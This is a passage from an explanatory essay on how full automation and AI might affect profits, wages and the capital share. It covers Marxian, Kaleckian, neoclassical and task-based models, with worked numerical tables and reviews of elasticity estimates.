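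The first denial makes Marx's conclusion true by definition. If profit means a gain in value measured by labor time, an economy without labor has none, but its owners might still keep producing and growing richer. heteconomist's *Implications of a Purely Mechanized Economy*, which also adopts the temporal interpretation, concludes that such an economy would no longer be capitalist, although people might still have to work to get what they need and somebody might still direct production by force. That may be a reasonable use of the word "capitalism", but as a forecast it differs a good deal from Mandel's expectation that the system would break down.

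Denying that the goods would have a price does lead to a forecast. Mandel (1967) predicted in *Intro. to Marxist Economic Theory* that general automation would create such abundance that selling things would become absurd. This could happen, but it depends on scarcity and ownership rather than on labor. In Pack's economy, somebody owns each computer, and a computer that makes gold cannot also make wheat, so both goods have a price. If anyone could have as many computers as they liked, those prices would disappear whether or not people worked, as a marginalist would also predict.

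Steedman and Pack show that profit without labor is possible, but they do not show how high it would be. Both examples take one method of production as given and leave out land and energy, which might become scarce as the machines multiply.

### Automated firms beside labor-intensive ones

Long before full automation, an economy will have some industries with hardly any workers and others with many. *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism* (Branko Milanovic, 2026) examines what Marx's theory implies for such an economy. The theory seems at first to imply that AI will destroy profits, although many people expect it to raise them. Milanovic argues that automation in one sector creates demand for work that only people can do, or that people do better, such as nursing, sports coaching, fine cooking and very good teaching. This second sector spends little on machines and produces a lot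 of surplus value. Competition then transfers part of that surplus value to the owners of the automated sector.

Milanovic gives no figures, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the automated sector uses machines and materials worth 900 and employs nobody. The labor-intensive sector spends 150 on machines and materials and 350 on wages, and its workers produce a surplus value of 350.

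| Sector | c | v | s | Value of output | Price of output | Profit received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 900 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 1,125 | 225 |
| Labor-intensive | 150 | 350 | 350 | 850 | 625 | 125 |
| Total | 1,050 | 350 | 350 | 1,750 | 1,750 | 350 |

The economy-wide rate of profit is 350/1,400, or 25 percent. At that rate the automated sector receives 225 on its capital of 900, although no surplus value arises there. The labor-intensive sector keeps only 125 of the 350 in surplus value that its workers produced. The website heteconomist has a similar example, in which a sector run entirely by robots earns the same 25 percent as a sector with workers.

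The automated sector can keep earning this much only if the rest of the economy grows with it. If the automated sector doubles its capital to 1,800 and nothing else changes, the rate of profit falls to 350/2,300, or 15.2 percent. Holding the rate at 25 percent would require the labor-intensive sector to double too, which at the same rate of exploitation means twice the wage bill. Cheaper machines or higher exploitation could reduce the number of workers needed, as they could in Marx's original argument.

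Milanovic expects the labor-intensive sector to grow because people will value human work more once machines can produce a rough substitute. He doubts that a computer-generated ice skater would be as popular as a human one. One reader of his essay replied that people formed this taste in a world where all such work was human. Children who grow up with AI-made music and writing may not share it, and the labor-intensive sector could then shrink from one generation to the next. If it disappeared, Milanovic's version of Marx would predict zero, as Mandel's does.

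### Who would buy the output

Mandel had another argument, which does not depend on labor time. He wrote in 1967 that production in a fully automated society would create no income, because no human being takes part in it, so nobody could buy the products. Mandel (1985), in *Marx, the Present Crisis and the Future of Labour*, repeats this as a joke. A factory manager asks a trade unionist what will become of the union when robots replace the workers, and the unionist asks what will become of the profits, since "robots unfortunately don't buy goods". Milanovic argues that the same holds in neoclassical economics, where profits would fall to zero, or close to it, for lack of demand unless a labor-intensive sector grew up or governments redistributed income on a huge scale.

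In Steedman's automated economy, though, all output is sold. The three industries buy the 5 units of software and 8 units of hardware from one another to replace what they have used up. Owners spend their profit of 1 on the one consumption good. Mandel's argument assumes that people earn income only by working. It therefore assumes that owners would have no income, which is what he needed to prove.

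Another reader of Milanovic's essay brought up a result from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. In an economy without government or foreign trade, all income (after replacing worn-out machines) is either wages or profits. All spending is workers' consumption, owners' consumption or investment in new capital. Income equals spending, so if workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out and

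profits = owners' consumption + investment.

Wages don't appear in the equation, so profits can exist without them. Kalecki argued that owners' spending determines their profits, because owners can decide how much to spend but not how much to earn.

In the hypothetical economy used earlier, wages are 55, net capital income is 30 and the capital stock is 300. Suppose that workers spend all their wages and owners spend 30 on consumption and new capital. If machines then take over every job and owners still spend 30, firms lose 55 in sales but save 55 in wages, so profits stay at 30 and the return on capital stays at 10 percent. Production, including the replacement of worn-out machines, falls from 100 to 45, and more than half of the machines stand idle. That would be a disaster for the former workers, and firms with so much idle equipment would probably invest less, which would reduce profits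 too. Profits would reach zero only if owners stopped both consuming and investing. To keep all the machines busy, owners would have to spend 85 instead of 30.

Milanovic's claim is therefore too strong even in Kalecki's theory, where spending may fall short of what an economy can produce. Neoclassical growth models rule it out, because they assume that owners invest whatever they do not consume, so all output is sold. But Kalecki's equation does not guarantee high profits. Rich owners may prefer to save without investing, and a collapse in demand could do serious damage while automation is still spreading.

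Governments could make up for missing demand, and both Milanovic and heteconomist discuss ways to do it, including a basic income. In Steedman's automated economy, a 40 percent tax on profits would give people without work enough to buy 0.4 of the consumption good, and owners would buy the other 0.6. Owners would earn 31.7 percent before tax and 19 percent after, still more than the 13.3 percent they earned when they employed workers.

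## Deriving the neoclassical prediction from how easily capital replaces labor

In neoclassical growth models, growth of the capital stock can lower the return that owners earn, but a lack of buyers cannot eliminate profits. The return can fall because an additional machine usually adds less to output than the one before it. How quickly the added output shrinks depends on how easily firms can use machines in place of people.

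### The growth model

The American economist Robert Solow published the standard model in 1956. In it, an economy produces output Y from a capital stock K and a quantity of labor L, according to a production function Y = F(K, L). Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both machines and workers doubles output. Doubling only the machines increases output by less, because there are not enough workers to make full use of them.

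As in Clark's theory, competition makes the wage equal to the marginal product of labor and the rent on a machine equal to the marginal product of capital. This rent is the return before depreciation. With constant returns to scale, wages and rents add up to total output, which leaves no pure profit.

Accumulating capital lowers rents and raises wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains this with hammers. A third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands, but hands become more valuable when there are plenty of hammers.

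Accumulation therefore tends to stop. A larger capital stock needs more replacement each year, and savers want a reward for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. Once the marginal product of capital falls to the depreciation rate plus that reward, nobody gains by adding to the stock. The stock grows again if technology makes workers more productive, so that each can use more equipment. Over the long run, accumulation and technological progress have roughly kept pace with each other. Wages have risen, and the capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

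### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much firms change the amount of capital they use per worker when the price of labor changes relative to the price of capital. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Spending on equipment then grows faster than spending on wages, so the capital share rises. If firms use only 5 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 0.5 and the capital share falls. At an elasticity of 1, the case known as Cobb-Douglas, the shares do not change.

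A function that economists often use allows any value of σ:

Y = [K^ρ/3 + 2L^ρ/3]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Its marginal products are

return before depreciation = (1/3)(Y/K)^(1/σ)
wage = (2/3)(Y/L)^(1/σ).

With one worker and one unit of capital, output is 1, the wage is 0.67 and the return is 0.33, whatever the elasticity. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and raising capital alone to 10 units raises output to 1/(1/30 + 2/3) = 1.43. The return falls to 0.143²/3, or 0.007, and the wage rises to 1.43² × 2/3, or 1.36. The table gives the results for other elasticities.

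| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Marginal product of capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (K = 1), any elasticity | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 0.007 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.44 | 0.07 | 33% |
| 2 | 2.96 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 61% |
| Perfect substitutes | 4.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 83% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital cuts its owners' total income from it to a fifth. Trammell and Patel compare them to the owners of oases in a desert, who keep digging until the desert is a swamp and water is almost free. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase in capital raises the owners' income more than fivefold. The worker's share of income falls from 67 to 39 percent, but the wage still rises by 72 percent. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, the wage does not change, because additional machines produce more without making anyone's work more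 valuable.

The wage doesn't fall in any row. Acemoglu (2024) explains that under competition and constant returns, more capital always raises wages as long as the techniques that firms can use don't change. Automation does change them. When a machine takes over part of a job, the formula changes, for example by moving weight from labor to capital. If labor's weight dropped from 2/3 to 1/2 when K is 1, the wage would fall from 0.67 to 0.50. But if the same shift happened when K is 10 and the elasticity is 1, the wage would rise from 1.44 to 1.58. Autor and Kausik prove more generally that the labor share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker.

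### Estimates of the elasticity

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital has long been a good substitute for labor, so incomes become ever more unequal as the rich accumulate capital. Most evidence contradicts his premise. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, analyzed 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and put the long-run US elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87.

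*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but the least precise studies tended to report the largest values, as one would expect if researchers mostly publish positive, statistically significant results. Correcting for this bias lowered the average to 0.5. It fell to 0.3, with a margin of error reaching up to 0.6, when the team gave more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use data on the return to capital as well as wages. The team concedes that which studies deserve more weight is partly a matter of judgment, but only a very different judgment would produce a number above 1.

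Trammell and Patel add evidence that does not depend on these regressions. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors also mostly try to save labor. If an economy had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that could do the same work, making the robots 1 percent better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1 percent better, so inventors would instead concentrate on improving the machines.

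Piketty's evidence was that in the mid-twentieth century Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since, yet the capital share dipped instead of rising. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who found that the capital stock and the capital share did move in opposite directions once he left out housing and allowed for depreciation and changes in the price of capital goods.

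All these figures describe equipment that needed people to run it. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cautions that they are not estimates for AI, and the few estimates for AI disagree. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, put the elasticity between AI capital and a combination of skilled workers and equipment at about 0.89. That makes AI a weak complement, but its weight in production is only about 2.4 percent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute. The elasticity is 2.58 if compute means all research compute, and roughly zero if it means the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of the largest models. Both estimates rest on only 27 observations, so neither deserves much confidence.

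The elasticity may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models computer vision and finds that the elasticity starts above 1 and later drops below 1, so the labor share falls and then recovers. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that current data mostly reflect a few companies that build AI, and that other firms have to reorganize before they can replace much labor with it. Early estimates of the elasticity may therefore be too low.

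Economists at Cambridge University raised a deeper objection in the mid-twentieth century, which *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) repeats for models of AI. Machines differ, so K has to be measured in money, and prices depend on how income is divided. In Steedman's three-industry economy from the previous section, the 5 units of software and 8 of hardware are worth 3.75 when the wage is 0.5, but 3.15 if the wage drops to zero and the technique stays the same. Firms seem to be using less capital, although the software and hardware are the same. An elasticity measured from such data may change as automation changes the division of income, so forecasts that depend on its exact value should be treated with caution.

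### Robots that can do any work

If a robot could do everything a worker does, the past elasticity of substitution between machines and people would matter much less. Output would be F(K, L + R), where K is ordinary equipment, L is the number of workers and R is the number of robots. Owners can add to both K and R. Once robots far outnumber workers, doubling both K and R would roughly double output, even if the number of workers stayed the same.

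Suppose the elasticity between equipment and labor is 1, so that Y = K^(1/3) × (L + R)^(2/3), and that a robot costs one unit of capital. With one worker and one unit of equipment, the wage is 0.67 and the return on capital before depreciation is 0.33. A robot could earn 0.67, twice as much as the equipment, so owners move a third of their capital into robots. This raises the return on all capital to 0.53. It also lowers the wage to 0.53, because no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to use a robot. From then on,

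Y = 0.53 × (all capital + workers),

and an additional unit of capital adds 0.53 to output, however much capital there already is. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* likewise considers a growing stock of capital and a fixed number of workers, which leaves aside the case where robots are possible but nobody builds them.

Growth no longer needs new technology. If owners save a quarter of output and 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year, capital eventually grows by 0.25 × 0.53 − 0.05, or about 8 percent a year. An invention that makes everything 20 percent more productive would permanently raise this rate to about 11 percent, whereas in Solow's model it would raise the level of output but not the long-run growth rate. Trammell and Patel take the fairly steady growth of the richest economies over centuries as a sign that labor has been the bottleneck so far.

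### Does the capital share go to 1?

In the robot example, the wage stays at 0.53 while owners' income grows with their capital. With 100 units of capital per worker, the capital share is 100/101, or 99 percent. Trammell and Patel make this argument about full automation, by which they mean that machines can make every good, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still have jobs and even high wages. Work that only people can do, such as athletic performances, would keep the labor share up only if people quickly shifted their spending toward it as machine-made goods became plentiful.

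Incomes would then be roughly as unequal as wealth. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. Trammell and Patel conclude that a global progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replied in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. He sees two ways it could. Capital could grow without limit, which requires its marginal product to stay above depreciation plus savers' impatience forever, however large the capital stock becomes. Or capital and labor could become perfect substitutes, which he thinks would make labor worthless. But in the first table the wage is 0.67 under perfect substitution, so the labor share would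 reach zero only if capital kept growing or robots became so cheap that the wage vanished.

How demanding this is depends on the elasticity. In the function used for the first table, with an elasticity of 0.5, the marginal product of capital falls toward zero, so accumulation always stops at some level of capital. With an elasticity of 2, the marginal product never drops below 1/9, or 11.1 percent.

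| Depreciation plus impatience | Capital per worker when accumulation stops | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.03 | 34% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 56% | 1.00 |
| 15% | 33 | 74% | 1.71 |
| 12% | 625 | 93% | 6.00 |
| 11% | Never stops | Approaches 100% | Grows without limit |

Albrecht's main point holds in this example. Easy substitution can raise the capital share to 60 or 70 percent and leave it there, an outcome he says Trammell and Patel leave out. The limit in a real economy is unknown, since the 11.1 percent comes from an invented function.

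He also argues that AI makes the condition harder to meet, because the progress that lets machines replace people also makes older machines obsolete. He considers a 30 percent yearly loss of value plausible for AI hardware, and Trammell and Patel cite the same figure for graphics chips. Adding 3 percent for impatience gives the 33 percent in the table's first row, where accumulation barely starts.

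This argument is weaker than it looks, because 33 percent is the yearly cost of a dollar's worth of hardware, and a dollar buys more computing capacity every year. Luduvice and Pinheiro estimate that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by about 27 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. At that pace, the yearly cost of a fixed amount of capacity drops from 33 percent of its original price to 24, 18, 13 and 9 percent over four years, which moves the economy from the top of the table to the bottom. If progress stopped instead, chips would no longer become obsolete, and the hurdle would fall to physical wear plus impatience, or 8 to 10 percent on Albrecht's figures. So obsolescence can delay accumulation but can't cap it permanently. Buildings and power plants don't get cheaper nearly as fast, so they are more likely to hold accumulation back.

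Obsolescence does reduce what owners keep. With perfect substitutes in the first table, they receive 3.33 of an output of 4. If 30 percent of their capital needs replacing every year, replacing it takes 3 of the 3.33, and their share of net income is 33 percent instead of 83.

Albrecht argues that savers who require a certain return will respond to a capital tax by saving less, which lowers wages. Suppose depreciation is 10 percent and savers require 5 percent. With a 50 percent tax on the net return, capital must earn 10 percent after depreciation, so the required gross return rises from 15 to 20 percent. In the table, capital per worker drops from 33 to 6.3 and the wage from 1.71 to 1.00, leaving workers much worse off before any redistribution of the revenue. Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would slow growth, and Albrecht's objection matters less once wages are a tiny part of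 income.

### Land, energy and other fixed factors

Robots and machines need materials, energy and land. If these cannot grow with the capital stock, returns to capital diminish again even though labor no longer limits production. Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources at around 5 percent and see few signs that it is rising. They expect it to approach 100 percent eventually, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but perhaps not for a long time.

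How long this takes depends on how easily capital can replace these resources. If the elasticity is 1 and resources always earn 5 percent of income, capital would have to grow about a million times larger before its return halved, which would take about fifty years at 30 percent growth a year. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return halves once capital has grown about ninefold, and by the time it has grown tenfold, resource owners' share of income has risen from 5 to 34 percent. A small share today is therefore weak evidence that resources won't matter later, just as a small labor share would be if the last workers couldn't be replaced.

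In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI capital grows while the stock of ordinary capital, which earns about a third of income, stays fixed. The labor share falls if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor is above 1, but the wage falls only if it is above about 3, which is one divided by ordinary capital's share of income. AI makes each worker more productive, but workers also have to share the ordinary capital with it, and above 3 the second effect is stronger. If the fixed factor earned only 5 percent of income, the threshold would be 20. If robots are perfect substitutes for people, any fixed factor makes wages fall as robots multiply, unless technology keeps improving.

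### When new technology cannot lower the average wage

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, worked out conditions under which new technology must raise the average wage. They assume constant returns to scale, perfect competition, a constant interest rate, and that capital goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. They compare economies that have finished adjusting.

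The reasoning is simplest with one kind of good and one kind of worker. In the hypothetical economy with an output of 100 and a capital stock of 300, depreciation and the normal return came to 33. If competition removed pure profit, workers would receive the other 67. If a new technology raises output to 110 with the same workers and machines, the cost of capital stays at 33 and total wages rise to 77. Firms may then add machines, but each must add at least as much output as it costs, so total wages do not fall. The labor share may still fall if firms add enough machines.

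When there are many kinds of workers, some can lose even if the average wage rises. Caselli and Manning prove that at least one kind must gain even if capital goods become relatively more expensive, and that all kinds gain if workers can move freely between occupations. In the published 2019 version, they more cautiously call a fall in everyone's wages "unlikely".

Full automation is unlikely to break the condition on prices, given how fast AI hardware is getting cheaper, but it could break the others. Competition would weaken if a few companies controlled the technology and raised their mark-ups. Land or rare minerals could replace labor as the scarce factor, and their owners would then receive the gains. Caselli and Manning mention both possibilities.

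The constant interest rate is more vulnerable than they thought. They saw no clear reason for technology to raise it, because in most models it depends on impatience and on the growth rate, which is zero in the economies they compare. Robots that can do any work can raise the growth rate permanently, and people who expect to be much richer later need a higher return to put off consumption. In the robot example, the return before depreciation jumped from 0.33 to 0.53 and the wage fell from 0.67 to 0.53. (Workers in Restrepo's model avoid this loss because it has no other scarce equipment that robots could draw away from people.)

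Caselli and Manning also recognize that their method fails for robots identical to people, because labor is then no longer in fixed supply. Such an economy finishes adjusting only when it reaches total abundance, with wages and all prices at zero. No economy could get there at once, so wages along the way depend on the price of robots and the productivity of the whole economy. In the robot example, if the price of a robot halves, the wage falls further, to 0.42, and the return rises to 0.84. At the original robot price, a 26 percent rise in economy-wide productivity would bring the wage back to 0.67, and any further rise would take it higher.

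## Deriving the task-based prediction while people still do some tasks

Robots that can do any work are an extreme case. So far, machines have taken over some tasks and left the rest to people, as task-based models describe. If a worker packs 20 boxes an hour for $20 and a machine packs 30 an hour for $24, a box costs $1.00 by hand and $0.80 by machine, so a firm in such a model uses the machine. If the worker earned only $15 an hour, a box would cost $0.75 by hand and the firm would not use the machine.

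Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit David Champernowne with the first model of this kind, in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, used the idea in a theory of growth. He found that only highly productive countries adopt labor-saving machines, because only their wages are high enough to make the machines profitable, and that these countries then pull further ahead. Machines reduce the demand for labor in the tasks they take over but raise it in the remaining tasks, where people now work alongside more capital. Zeira's model adds no new tasks, so the labor share eventually falls to zero.

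### A worked example

Suppose that every task receives the same share of spending, whatever it costs. This amounts to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 1. Machines do a fraction I of the tasks and people do the rest, and one unit of capital or labor completes one unit of any task it can do. Each automated task then gets K/I units of capital, each remaining task gets L/(1 − I) units of labor, and output is

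Y = (K/I)^I × (L/(1 − I))^(1 − I).

People do a fraction 1 − I of the tasks, so they receive that fraction of income. The wage is (1 − I)Y/L and the return on capital is I × Y/K. The example uses one unit of labor throughout and leaves out depreciation. The units are arbitrary, so a return of 0.63 does not mean 63 percent a year.

| | Automated share of tasks, I | Capital, K | Output | Wage | Return on capital | Labor share |
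|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1/3 | 1 | 1.89 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 67% |
| Just after automation | 1/2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| After capital has grown | 1/2 | 2.52 | 3.17 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 50% |

When the automated share of tasks rises from a third to a half, the wage falls by 21 percent. The wage is the labor share multiplied by output per worker. The loss of tasks to machines (the displacement effect) cuts the labor share by a quarter, while output rises by only 6 percent (the productivity effect). The return on capital rises from 0.63 to 1.00.

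A return of 1.00 gives owners a reason to build more machines. If they were content with 0.63 before, they keep building until the return falls back to 0.63, and by then capital has grown to 2.52. The wage is now 1.59, 26 percent higher than before automation. The labor share is 50 percent both at this point and just after automation, when workers had lost a fifth of their pay, so we cannot tell from the labor share alone whether wages have risen or fallen.

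The effect on wages therefore depends on how fast capital grows in response to automation. In the example, capital has to grow by 59 percent to bring the wage back to 1.26. If automation speeds up the growth of capital by 5 percentage points a year, that takes nine or ten years, and the full adjustment takes nineteen. Many workers would have lower wages for a large part of their careers because of automation, even though it raises wages in the long run.

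Firms may also automate more tasks in the meantime. Just after automation, a worker and a machine cost the same per task, so firms have no reason to automate further. Once capital has grown, a worker costs two and a half times as much as a machine. If machines could do any task, firms would then automate 72 percent of tasks, and the wage would drop back to 1.00. Workers in the table end up better off because machines still cannot do half of the work.

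As in the neoclassical model, automation harms workers less when capital is plentiful. With more than about 7.4 units of capital per worker, automating slightly more than half of the tasks would raise the wage immediately, even if capital did not grow further.

The example is also a check on Marx. Between the first and last rows, capital per unit of wages, c/v, doubles from 0.79 to 1.59. But the rate of exploitation also doubles, from 50 to 100 percent, and Marx's rate of profit rises from 28 to 39 percent. The real wage grows, but not by enough to lower the rate of profit.

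### New tasks

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that new technology automates some tasks but also creates others that people do better than machines, such as repairing computers. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, of which machines do 50. If it adds 50 tasks and people do all of them, machines do 50 out of 150, and the labor share rises from a half back to two thirds. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

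New tasks need not appear as fast as machines take over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from industry data that, over the three decades before 2019, displacement in the United States sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement weakened. They attribute slower employment growth to these changes and to slower productivity growth.

Nakamura and Zeira are more optimistic, and find that unemployment caused by automation should eventually disappear. They assume that firms adopt all new tasks and all new machines, and that the labor share never falls to zero. Firms keep buying new machines only if wages stay high, and wages stay high only if new tasks arrive faster than machines take over old ones. Under these assumptions, automation displaces a shrinking fraction of workers each year.

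This result depends heavily on the assumption about the labor share, which Nakamura and Zeira describe as an assumption about the future. It holds in their model because each further task needs a more expensive machine than the last. AI might break that pattern, since a system that can do many kinds of work does not need a new and costlier machine for each. New tasks also benefit workers differently in their model. They raise wages but leave the labor share unchanged, because old tasks are never dropped and firms can borrow any amount at a fixed interest rate.

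### When the return stays high

In the worked example, the wage reaches 1.59 only if owners keep investing until the return is back at 0.63. Textbook growth models assume that they do, so in these models technology cannot permanently change the return. Caselli and Manning's result on the average wage depends on the same assumption.

Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022), in *Uneven Growth*, gave up this assumption. Households in their model build up fortunes and sometimes lose them completely, for instance because the heirs spend everything. Other households have to replace this lost wealth, and they only hold a larger stock of capital if it pays more. In the long run,

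return − impatience = p × γ × net capital share,

where p is the yearly chance of losing a fortune and γ measures how reluctant people are to put off consumption. If p is 4 percent and γ is 2 (numbers chosen only for illustration), a rise in the net capital share from 25 to 35 percent raises the return by 0.8 percentage points permanently.

Suppose the return in the worked example settles at 0.79 instead of 0.63. Capital then stops growing at 1.59, and the wage is 1.26, the same as before automation. Output is a third higher, but the whole gain has gone to owners, whose income has doubled. This is how Moll and his co-authors explain stagnant wages in a growing economy. Wages can fall even in the long run for workers whose tasks are easiest to automate.

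Interest rates on government bonds have fallen since the 1980s, which seems to contradict them. They reply that rich households mostly hold other assets, such as shares and businesses, whose returns have risen, and that low interest rates even help investors who borrow. They estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose by 0.5 to 2 percentage points after 1980, and that the gap between that return and the level that impatience and economic growth would explain widened by 1.5 to 3.5 points.

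Moll and colleagues simulated the automation of routine jobs since 1980. In the simulation, real wages fell at the bottom and middle of the income distribution, and income inequality at the top rose by about 75 percent as much as it did in the data. But they chose the amount of automation to match the observed fall in the labor share. If growing market power or other causes produced part of that fall, automation explains less of the rise in inequality too.

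### Weak links

The worked example assumes that spending on each task never changes, so more machines can raise output without limit even if they do only half of the tasks. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, think this is wrong because tasks depend on each other. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, a rubber seal that became brittle in the cold and caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to explode in 1986, although the rest of the machine was sound. In this literature, a weak link is an essential task that limits production however plentiful everything else is.

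*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models weak links by setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. The effect is easiest to see with an elasticity of 0.5 and two equally important tasks, one for machines and one for people. Output is then 1/(0.5/M + 0.5/H), where M is what the machines produce and H is what the people produce, which stays at 1.

| Machine output, M | Total output | Capital share | Wage |
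|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% | 1.65 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 1.96 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 |

As machines produce more, the price of their output falls faster than its quantity grows, so the machines' owners receive less and less. Nearly all income goes to workers because they do the scarce task.

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the gain from making some tasks unlimited. If those tasks account for a share s of all costs and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

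(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, and by 2 percent at 0.5. Cognitive work that someone could do remotely at a computer accounts for perhaps a third of GDP. Making all of it unlimited would raise GDP by 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, by 50 percent at 0.5 and by 238 percent at 0.75. The formula leaves out additional capital and any faster research that would follow, so these are not forecasts of AI's total effect.

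The prediction therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti point to estimates for capital and labor, which are mostly below 1. They treat these as an upper limit, since firms that substitute capital for labor can also change which tasks they automate. There is also some historical support for an elasticity below 1. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet income per person still grows by about 2 percent a year, and the share of income that goes to computers has fallen since 2000. All this evidence comes from machines that did a limited range of tasks.

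Weak links can also raise pay within a single job. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) uses this to explain why there are more radiologists than in 2016, at higher pay, although the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that year that hospitals should stop training them. Radiologists do more than read scans, and automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can make the remaining 25 percent more valuable. Jones expects ride-hailing drivers to lose out because AI may automate their whole job. The outcome for radiologists also depends on demand. If each radiologist could handle four times as many patients but there were only twice as many to treat, half of the radiologists would be unnecessary.

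### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti used their model to work out how much past growth depended on automation. They measure growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after accounting for additional capital and labor. In American private business it averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. They divide it up as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

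The baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth, is about −0.1 percent a year. Machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. With an average capital share of 0.35, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year.

If firms automate a task as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, the switch itself saves them nothing. In the worked example, though, output jumped by 6 percent because the new machines cost half as much as the workers they replaced. When the costs are equal, firms gain only afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while a person doing the same task would barely improve. The switch could matter more with AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) show in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that when AI carries out several steps in a row, the usual rule for dividing work between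 people and machines can fail, and better AI can raise productivity unevenly.

Jones and Tonetti then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks already done by machines would have become ever cheaper, so the capital share would have fallen to nearly zero by 2023 instead of reaching 42 percent. Further progress in machines would eventually have added almost nothing to growth, because it applied to an ever smaller part of the economy.

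The figure of 87 percent depends heavily on the assumed elasticity between tasks. It falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if it is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have declined without further automation. The figure also depends on how many tasks firms automated in each decade, for which no statistics exist. Jones and Tonetti used an AI research tool from OpenAI to list essential tasks and judge when each was automated, a measurement they call "heroic". By this measure, the automated share in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. If automation had proceeded at half that speed, the machines' lead over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6, and the minimum loss from freezing automation would shrink to almost nothing. The data are therefore consistent with a large role for automation but do not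 establish one.

### Three outcomes for the capital share

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. In one simulation, machines keep improving as they have in private business, and growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. People in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the other, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and around 2060 the model breaks down because income becomes infinite. This second simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run American average, so it assumes a break with the past from the start.

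What happens to the capital share depends on whether people keep any tasks forever.

| Tasks that people do in the long run | Capital share | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None, after some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |
| A fraction that shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | Stays near 36 or 37% | Rises slowly toward 19% a year, or explodes if all machines improve like computers |
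| A few percent, permanently | Falls to zero | Falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their tasks |

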